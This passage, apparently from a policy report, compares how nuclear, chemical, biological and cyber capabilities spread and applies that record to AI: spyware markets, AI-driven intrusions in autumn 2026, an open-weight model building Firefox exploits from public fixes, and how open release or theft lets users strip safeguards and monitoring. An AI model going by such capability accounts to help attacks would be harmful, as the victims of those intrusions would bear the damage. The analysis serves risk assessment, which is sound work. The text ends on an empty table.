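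Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or phone forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. They classed 44 as autocracies, and 56 had bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. The NCSC estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought intrusion software in the previous decade. NCSC (2024) warned in the foreword to its annual review that the spread of advanced tools was "lowering the barrier for entry to criminals and states alike".

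These buyers depend on their suppliers more than a nuclear state does. Israel's defence ministry can refuse an export licence, and a company can cut off a customer, whose spyware would then stop working as phones are updated. Spyware has helped governments find journalists and dissidents, some of whom they later jailed, but it is made for surveillance and cannot shut down a power station. The market has probably added no states that could kill 1,000 people by cyberattack, though it has more than doubled the number that can carry out a sophisticated intrusion, if the Council's 34 and the NCSC's 80 are roughly comparable.

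### More attacks in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026, AI had made it cheaper to break into computer systems. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The attackers were using software that was built for authorised security tests and relies on AI agents for much of the work. They ran it with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally bought access to closed models.

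The centre wrote that none of the weaknesses the attacks exploited was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its judgement that the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability". The centre's post still described "an uplift in capability", because the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Both statements can be true if the same people are attacking more often. In that case, the number of attacks could rise steeply without much change in the number of actors able to carry one out.

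The rise seems to have been sudden. As recently as 3 November, officials said experts were not yet seeing exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Japan has the clearest figures. Its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of breaches by unauthorised access from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September total at 303, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's totals don't separate them from the rest. One attack on a cloud provider can lead several of its customers to file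 reports, so the number of attacks may have grown more slowly than the number of reports. However, the figures leave out banks and telecommunications companies.

On 5 December the FBI issued a warning titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and an executive order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI said that attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, around the world since at least October, but it named no victims and gave no count.

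ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It also describes a widely abused attack tool that a hosting site removed on 8 October. A survey of internet data up to late November found 8,427 installations of the tool, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the survey doesn't show how many attackers had the tool. But it suggests that withdrawing free software has little effect once people have copied it.

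### The cost of a working attack

Official warnings rarely show what an attack cost. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured the cost in an experiment with the Firefox web browser. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixes a security flaw, it publishes the new code before every user has the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to use it. Few people had the expertise to do this.

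In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Working from public security fixes, the model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a hostile web page. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attack took 12 hours to produce. None of the companies that supplied access to the model blocked the work.

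The $1,000 figure is the cost of one more attack after all the preparation is done. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic offline setup. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay some of that, although one group could do the preparation and sell the result to others. Attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after the team had spent a similar sum. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

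Anthropic, the American AI company, had already reported the same ability in a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 was not necessarily better, because Epoch's test required only one success against each release, and a release can contain many fixes. But more people could now use the ability. Anthropic had limited Mythos to trusted defenders in April. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a downloadable model had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also puts the lag in cyber skills at only six to seven months.

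### What the factoring records measure

Progress against encryption is easier to measure, because anyone can check whether an attempt succeeded. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. Since 1991, researchers have tested themselves on a public list of such numbers. In 2020 an academic team set a record by factoring one that was 829 bits long, which took the equivalent of a single processor core running for about 2,700 years.

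The record then fell twice in 16 days. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that he had factored an 896-bit number on 19 September, using Anthropic's model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that AI agents had adapted existing free software to run on graphics processors, the chips that also run AI models, and that the machines would otherwise have been idle.

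By the standard formula for the best general method, the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. A 1024-bit number, the length of many older encryption keys, takes roughly 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. Weis thinks many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors can now break such keys. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adds that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. By the same formula, a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as the one Weis factored.

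AI supplied much of the programming skill in these cases, and the remaining obstacle was hardware. Lu and Weis both worked at AI companies, where idle processors are easier to find than elsewhere. The number of organisations able to break an old key has therefore grown, but few individuals could do it alone. An attacker who broke one could read old messages or forge a digital signature, which may help with an intrusion but would not by itself hurt anyone.

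### Has catastrophic capability spread too?

The public record suggests that cyber capability has spread widely but catastrophic cyber capability has not. More than 80 states can buy sophisticated intrusion tools, and criminals can run a capable AI model for the price of a laptop. But the attacks that damaged machinery or cut off power came from a few strong states, and none of the attacks killed anybody. No actor has shown that it could kill 100,000 people by cyberattack.

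However, the record is better evidence of use than of capability. A state that could black out an enemy's cities has good reasons to wait for a war. If we assume that the United States, Russia, China and Israel could each kill 1,000 people by cyberattack, about four actors meet the lower threshold. The count could be higher if Iran or North Korea has hidden capabilities beyond those it has used. Those first four states already have nuclear weapons, so, as with biological weapons, counting them adds no states to the list of those with a catastrophic capability.

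AI could change this if it supplied the knowledge of industrial systems that Lindsay thought only strong states could gather. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. The autumn's attacks fit that forecast. But on 1 December the NCSC published a more urgent warning about the most advanced models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's technology chief, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could still be no deadlier than the one on Ukraine's grid in 2015, because getting into a power company's network is much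 easier than keeping the electricity off for weeks.

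## Which explanations of proliferation fit the record?

Nuclear weapons almost stopped spreading even though dozens of countries could have built them. The number of states with chemical weapons fell, while hacking tools reached more than 80 governments in a couple of decades. Possible explanations for this uneven record include what states can build, what they want, what the great powers allow, and what armed forces can absorb. Scholars developed nearly all of these explanations for nuclear weapons, so the chemical, biological and cyber records are a useful check on them.

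### Technology, industry and foreign help

The simplest theory is that states build nuclear weapons once they can. If so, the number of nuclear-armed states should rise as industry and technical knowledge spread, which is what most forecasters of the 1960s expected. Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this idea with an early statistical model and found that political and military circumstances, rather than technical ability alone, explained which countries acquired the bomb. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about 30 countries could build nuclear weapons in a crash programme, at a time when eight had them.

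A narrower theory, about foreign help, fits the record better. In *Importing the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that states were more likely to produce nuclear weapons if they received "sensitive" assistance or had strong industries of their own. Sensitive assistance, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, means help designing a weapon, a supply of bomb material, or help building a plant to make it. France assisted Israel from 1959 to 1965, and Kroenig (2010) notes that Israel is widely thought to have built its first weapon by 1967. But a government that receives this kind of help has usually asked for it, often because it already wants a bomb, so some of the apparent effect of assistance may be due to motive.

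*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that strategic position mattered most in suppliers' decisions about whether to provide nuclear help, and that the data did not support economic explanations. A supplier that can send forces into a region has more reason to refuse than one that cannot, because it loses freedom of action when a country there gets the bomb.

The chemical record is strong evidence against the simple theory. According to the American estimates of 1989, far more states could make lethal agents in quantity than had stockpiled them. Biotechnology has become far cheaper since the 1970s, but the number of biological weapons programmes has not risen to match. Foreign help did matter in some cases, such as Libya's.

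Cyberattacks fit the theory best, at least those that only break into computers. Leaked and commercial hacking tools quickly reached governments that had not built them. Attacks that wreck machinery have spread much less.

### Security, domestic politics and prestige

Other scholars focus on why states want nuclear weapons. The most common explanation is that they face a serious military threat, especially from a nuclear-armed rival. A state too weak to build its own weapons can rely on a nuclear-armed ally instead. If this explanation is right, proliferation should spread from rival to rival, and states should hold back when they have a credible alliance or a threat has passed. South Africa is a good example of restraint after a threat has passed. When President de Klerk explained why it had disarmed, he cited a ceasefire in Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War.

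Sagan objects that scholars often start with a decision to build a bomb and then look for the threat that "must" have caused it. He proposes two explanations besides security. One is domestic politics, where scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. The other is norms, where governments decide based on whether they think a modern and respected state should have the bomb.

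India is his main case for domestic politics. If security had come first, India should have rushed to build a bomb after China's test in 1964, or worked hard to find a nuclear power to protect it. It did neither. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of the cost. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the cost of the reactors. A later head of the commission stopped the preparations.

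Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test with advice from a small circle of aides and scientists. Her defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and her foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. India was in a severe recession, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of why she agreed to it.

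France is Sagan's example of a country that sought the bomb for prestige. Its government began secret weapons research in December 1954, almost two years before the Suez crisis that many accounts treat as the cause. West Germany, Italy, Norway and other European countries also faced the Soviet Union, and none of them built a bomb. President Charles de Gaulle described the weapon as a condition of French independence and rank. Sagan argues that by the 1990s the Non-Proliferation Treaty had changed what counted as respectable. Ukraine's parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the treaty in 1994, although polls the year before had put support for keeping nuclear weapons as high as 45 per cent. Ukraine disarmed even though some security theorists had warned that Russia threatened its independence and that only nuclear weapons would protect it. Russia's later invasions proved them right about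 the threat. Western money and doubts about whether Ukraine could ever fire the weapons probably also contributed to its decision to disarm.

Farago (2025) defends the security model by replying that governments had security concerns in each of Sagan's cases, and that politics and norms can only supplement those concerns as explanations. That may be true of most programmes, but many more countries have faced threats than have built nuclear weapons, so a threat alone is a weak predictor of whether a country will build them.

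Alliance guarantees help to explain why some states that could have built a bomb did not. West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry and dangerous neighbours, but also American protection. But Britain and France both built weapons as members of NATO. It is also hard to separate the effect of a guarantee from the effect of the troops who make it credible. The historian Hal Brands raises this doubt about West Germany and South Korea in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017).

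The type of government may matter too. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argue that dictators who face few checks are more likely to want nuclear weapons. Many studies found that the type of government made little difference to whether a state pursued them, but Way and Weeks argue that these studies overlooked this kind of dictatorship. The pattern is similar for chemical weapons. Four of the seven states that acquired them between 1983 and 1989 (Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea) had such rulers.

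Each of Sagan's models explains part of the record for other weapons. Security explains why Iran wanted chemical weapons after Iraq had used them against it, but not why the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme after its nuclear force was secure. Domestic politics explains the Soviet case better, because the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded military leaders to back a technology in his own field, much as Bhabha had tried to do in India. Chemical and biological weapons seem to have brought governments little prestige, and most states hid them. By contrast, many governments have announced military cyber commands that could probably do little in a war, and some may want the status or the budget more than the weapon.

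### Opportunity and willingness in one model

Statistical studies combine supply and demand. Jo and Gartzke group the causes into opportunity, which covers materials, engineers and money, and willingness, which covers rivals, allies and domestic politics. A state needs some of both. Many researchers use a hazard model, a method that medical researchers also use to study survival. It estimates the chance that a country will start a programme, or acquire a weapon, in a given year if it has not already done so. The basic form is:

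h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard in year t, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard for a country where every x is zero. Each x is a characteristic, such as having a nuclear-armed ally, and each b is a weight that researchers estimate from past cases. When x rises by one, the hazard is multiplied by exp(b).

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 1 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, that a hostile neighbour triples that chance and that an ally's guarantee halves it. Over 20 years, the chance is about 18 per cent for a country with neither, 46 per cent for one with only a hostile neighbour and 26 per cent for one with both. Because the effects multiply, even a strong motive adds little to the chance if a country has almost no technical capacity.

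Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, applied hazard models to data that separated three stages on the way to a weapon. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak ties to the world economy. Jo and Gartzke found that security concerns and technical capability helped explain which states started programmes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, although governments with no interest in a bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

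In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested how robust such findings were, using three methods described in Solingen and Malnight's *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023). He reran the analyses with many combinations of variables to see whether each result survived. He fitted models to some of the cases and used them to predict the others. He also used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides the data and can find complicated combinations of causes. Most variables did not robustly explain the pattern of proliferation, and the predictions were little better than those of an extremely simple model.

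This is unsurprising given how few cases there are. The studies had proposed 31 variables to explain proliferation, about three for every state that has acquired a bomb. New nuclear states are also so rare that it is hard to be right more often than a forecaster who always predicts none. By the dates used here, that forecaster would have been right in 72 of the 82 years from 1945 to 2026, but would have missed every new nuclear state.

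Bell left open the possibility that these causes matter. A variable may be a poor measure of the thing it represents, or may work indirectly. Solingen and Malnight give trade as an example. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee turned the economy towards exports in 1964, when trade was still low, so that year's trade figures would not show the change of policy. They think a ruling coalition's desire to join the world economy is a better predictor, and they associate it with decisions since the 1970s to give up nuclear weapons. Park's own record is mixed evidence for this, because his government began a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, which American pressure later helped to stop.

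The causes of proliferation may also have changed since 1945. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) fitted models to successive periods, tested how well each predicted other periods, and found that the causes had shifted. Anyone applying a formula from the early nuclear age to a new technology would need evidence that it still holds.

### Suppliers, buyers and great powers

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) explains the spread of the bomb by the balance between competition among nuclear suppliers and great powers' efforts to restrain them. When a buyer can set suppliers against one another, the price falls and, more importantly, the conditions of sale weaken, because a seller that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract.

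Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters". Their best tool is a cartel of suppliers that refuses to sell plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium and insists on inspections for reactors. She argues that such a cartel is easiest to organise when one power dominates, harder when there are two powers and hardest when there are several, and that intense rivalry adds to the difficulty. To test the theory, she traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or plutonium plants.

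| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states, Gheorghe | With India dated to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, intense rivalry | 7 | 6 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, milder rivalry | 2 | 3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 1 |

By her dates, the rate fell from one new nuclear state about every four years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years. But she counts India from its 1974 test. Counting it from 1988, when it had usable weapons, gives one new state about every five years in both Cold War periods, so the first slowdown disappears. Her date does suit a theory about supply, since India had obtained much of its technology before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. The slowdown after 1991 appears with either date. However, Pakistan and North Korea had help from smuggling networks, which a cartel of governments cannot easily control.

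Gheorghe thinks suppliers sell nuclear technology mainly to gain market share, while Kroenig finds little sign of economic motives. The difference matters for policy because a supplier that wants business might accept a rule that also binds its competitors, while one that wants to strengthen a friendly state might break it.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) emphasizes cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Coercion was practical only against a few holdouts, so the superpowers needed most states to comply voluntarily. States were more willing to comply if they expected their rivals to go without nuclear weapons too. Coe and Vaynman examined how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the Nonproliferation Treaty or broke it, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation.

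The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to *Article Review Forum 68*, gives more weight to the wider Cold War. He argues that nuclear parity and Soviet fears about West Germany drove the superpowers to cooperate, but that both put other strategic interests ahead of nonproliferation when they had to choose. The United States did so with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Its defence secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

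Outside pressure may also explain why civil nuclear power has not led to many bombs. A power programme trains engineers, can produce plutonium and gives a government an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. But Miller found that countries with such programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they were already pursuing them, to succeed. Power programmes attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies because they involve regular purchases abroad, known scientists and inspected buildings. They also give a country more to lose from sanctions. Miller suggests that the fear that nuclear energy would spread weapons was partly a self-defeating prophecy, since it led governments to create these restraints. With so few weapons programmes to compare, his tests could have missed a modest effect.

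Enforcement fits the chemical record fairly well. Chemical weapons spread in the 1980s, when exporters were only starting to coordinate their controls and foreign governments did little to punish Iraq for using gas. The number of states with these weapons fell after the Cold War, as the Chemical Weapons Convention brought inspections. The biological treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of the powers that might have enforced it, was secretly breaking it. There is no effective cartel for cyber tools, because the great powers use them constantly and private firms compete to sell them. These tools have spread quickly, as Gheorghe's logic implies.

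Her theory also implies that nuclear proliferation will speed up as the world moves from one dominant power to several. Bell and Anderson (2023) likewise expect American policy to become less effective because of a less favourable balance of power, political division at home and declining legitimacy abroad. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia would undermine the cooperation behind the treaty. No state has joined the nuclear powers since 2006, but new programmes can take a decade or more to produce a weapon.

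### The cost of adopting a weapon

Michael Horowitz, who also helped to compile the disputed chemical weapons data, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who can use an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. He predicts that cheap innovations that require little change will spread quickly, and that only rich states will adopt expensive ones. If an innovation mainly requires new habits and structures, he expects young or flexible organisations to do better than old ones, even when the old ones have more money.

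Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but, in Horowitz's view, require less change in the armed forces. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for established groups to adopt. Newer militant groups took it up, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA mostly kept to the methods they knew.

The theory fits cyberattacks particularly well. A government can buy spyware without reorganising much, but an attack that destroys machinery requires engineers, spies and programmers to work together for months. The theory also fits Aum Shinrikyo, which had the money for biological weapons but not the patience or discipline. It explains less well why Sweden and Japan chose not to adopt nuclear weapons when they could have. Analysts may also find it much easier to judge how much organisational change an innovation requires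 once they know who succeeded.

### Cryptography as a precedent

Cryptography, the science of codes, is a better guide than nuclear history to a technology that people can copy. Until the 1970s, a few governments employed most of the leading experts and kept their best methods secret. Between 1969 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency did not reveal the work until 1997, but the secrecy had stopped mattering long before then, because the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 and the RSA method followed a year later.

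The US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by classing it as a munition and restricting its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. In 1993 the government proposed a chip that would encrypt calls but let officials decode them with a stored key, and hardly anyone wanted it. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that took 56 hours to break a message encrypted with the official American standard. The government relaxed most of its export rules in 2000. By 2016 WhatsApp was encrypting the messages of a billion people by default.

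Cheap computers and published methods ended the monopoly on strong encryption in about 25 years. Controls delayed its use in commercial products, but they could not make a method secret again once researchers had published it.

However, encryption mainly helps defenders. Each extra bit in an ordinary secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, but adds little work for the user. Moving from the 56-bit keys of the old standard to 128-bit keys multiplies the attacker's search by more than a billion trillion. Cheaper computing therefore helped people hide messages more than it helped others read them. Ransomware gangs now use the same methods to lock their victims' files. But encryption did not by itself give anyone the power to kill thousands of people, so its spread is better evidence of how hard it is to stop copying than of how much harm copying leads to.

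### What slowed the spread, and what applies to AI

None of these theories fits all four records. Ability limits which states could acquire a weapon, motives determine which of those try, and enforcement or poor organisation stops some of the ones that do. The features that kept the number of actors low also differed by weapon, and AI shares only some of them.

For AI, the answer depends on whether an actor trains a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) or runs an open-weight model that somebody else trained. Training requires large data centres full of advanced chips, which few organisations can afford. A person who downloads a trained model avoids nearly all of that, though a biological attacker would still need laboratory skills.

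| Feature that slowed spread | Where it mattered most | Training a frontier model | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Nuclear | Partly present: few companies make the best chips | Mostly absent: rented processors are often enough |
| Large, visible plants | Nuclear | Present: large data centres | Absent |
| Tacit knowledge | Biological, destructive cyberattacks | Present: experienced research teams | Mostly absent for using the model, present for laboratory work |
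| Low military value | Biological, and chemical for many states | Absent | Absent |
| Enforcement | Nuclear, chemical | Partly present: export controls on chips | Mostly absent: nobody can recall the copies |

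## How quickly does a new AI capability reach more actors?

A model that matches today's frontier models is usually free to download within a year, and often within a few months. Falling training costs also increase the number of capable actors, but much more slowly.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how a capability spreads as training gets cheaper. A developer spends money on compute, meaning computing operations, and uses the compute to train a model. Better hardware buys more compute for each dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. In simplified notation:

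p = A(H(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, H converts dollars into compute, and A converts compute into performance, p, such as a test score. H and A both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance each year, so the largest spenders can reach levels nobody has reached before.

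Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, whose budgets stay constant. Suppose a dangerous capability appears in any model that passes a certain score. The large developer reaches that score first, the company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually the individual does too. By then, the developer's newest model scores far higher than either of theirs.

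A model that can help someone kill 100,000 people can still do so after better models exist, unless defences have improved. The number of dangerous actors therefore depends mainly on the access effect. The performance effect matters because it gives leading developers time to prepare. For example, a company with the best model could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere, because even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had helped to design.

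Large developers may not always be the first to reach a dangerous capability, because some could appear in specialised models that need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released the same year. Leaders can also lose their advantage where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gives almost no advantage in that task.

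The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms, and that actors use only AI models they trained themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their budgets fastest and keep many improvements secret, while other actors can use AI models that someone else trained.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose five actors can afford a training run that costs $1 billion. Suppose also that the cost of matching the resulting model falls threefold each year, and that the number of actors who can afford it rises in inverse proportion to the cost. After three years, the cost would have fallen 27-fold, to about $37 million, and 135 actors could afford it.

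The general formula is:

N = 5 × r^(a × t)

N is the number of actors able to pay after t years, and r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. The exponent a depends on how budgets are distributed across organisations. When a is 1, halving the cost doubles the number of actors. The exponent is lower if few organisations have mid-sized budgets, and higher if many do. The table shows the number of actors after three years.

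| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $125 million | 14 | 40 | 113 |
| Threefold | $37 million | 26 | 135 | About 700 |
| Fivefold | $8 million | 56 | 625 | About 7,000 |

The spread of budgets matters at least as much as how fast the cost falls. With a threefold yearly fall, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the answer by 27. Forecasters have estimated the fall in cost several times, but they know much less about how many organisations could and would spend $37 million on a training run. An actor also needs chips, data and experienced engineers, so the figures are closer to a maximum than to a forecast.

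### How fast the cost is falling

Image recognition has the longest record. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. They also report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Combined with the improvement in hardware, this implies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, with a range of 2.6-fold to 7.5-fold.

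Individual models fit this range. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies a fall of about threefold a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, and V3 scores higher than GPT-4 on the index Epoch AI uses to compare models. These costs imply a fall of about fivefold a year, though DeepSeek's figure excludes staff and earlier experiments.

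Some informal estimates are far higher, at up to 60-fold a year for a developer that only wants to catch up with an existing model. At that rate, the formula in the worked example would give more than a million actors after three years, far more than could find the engineers they would need. These estimates also cover only training. Many newer models use much of their computation when they answer a question, so a model that is cheap to train may be expensive to use.

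Small developers may have gained less from better algorithms than the averages imply. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs. If so, the access effect is weaker for actors with small budgets, the group it is supposed to help.

Meanwhile, the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that includes the cost of running models for customers.

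### How many organisations have trained large models

In 2020 OpenAI was the only organisation with a language model as large as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. By the end of 2024, at least 15 organisations had passed that level. The data that Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models includes at least ten of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, 01.AI and the Allen Institute for AI. The count also includes the research collaboration BigScience, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the American company Databricks, and Microsoft and Nvidia, which trained a model jointly. A full search would find more.

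At the rate Pilz and colleagues give, better hardware would have made this much compute only about five times cheaper between mid-2020 and the end of 2024. Yet the number of organisations grew at least fifteenfold, probably because many became willing to spend more after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An estimate that left out such changes in demand, as the worked example does, would have been too low. The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s also ignored demand, but that made them too high.

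Fewer organisations have trained larger models. Estimates from Epoch AI and its earlier study indicate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba had each trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times the compute of GPT-3, by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind almost certainly had too, which would make seven. Some of these estimates are speculative, and the data lack figures for many of the newest closed models. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030.

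Such counts increasingly miss actors who have a capability but haven't trained a model themselves. A company that can download a better model than it could build has little reason to pay for its own training run.

### Getting a model without training one

The easiest way to use a frontier model is to pay its developer for access. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But the developer keeps the model on its own computers, so it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Paid access therefore gives many people most of a model's capabilities, while would-be attackers get only what the safeguards fail to block. The illegal resale of access that British officials reported in autumn 2026 weakens one of these controls, because the developer no longer knows who the user is.

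Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer control how the model is used or take it back. Users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it without monitoring. Every actor who can run the model then has the capability, and far more actors can run it than could have trained it. In the worked example, an actor with $1 million would have to wait more than six years before it could afford to match the $1 billion model, but it could have that model the same day if one of the original five published it.

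Running the largest models still takes some money. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Storing them at one byte each takes a terabyte of memory, about 30 times what a top gaming graphics card has. But anyone can rent a suitable server, or pay one of the many companies that run open models for customers.

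A developer can also imitate a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is usually called distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training a small Meta model to imitate an OpenAI model fairly well, using 52,000 examples that the OpenAI model had written. Later that year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that such imitations copied the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge.

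Imitation has since become more effective. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a mid-sized Alibaba model on the output of its R1 model. According to Epoch AI, the resulting model answered 62 per cent of questions correctly on a graduate-level science test, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using this method, known as distillation, on Anthropic's models. An imitator needs many answers from the stronger model, so a developer can slow imitation by limiting who may use its best models.

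A trained model is a set of files, so an actor who steals a copy gets the result of the whole training run. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. A leak like this has the same effect as an open release, whereas a government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, which would add one actor to the count.

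### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by finding when closed models first reached the same level as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

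Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models themselves. AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | What the researchers compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
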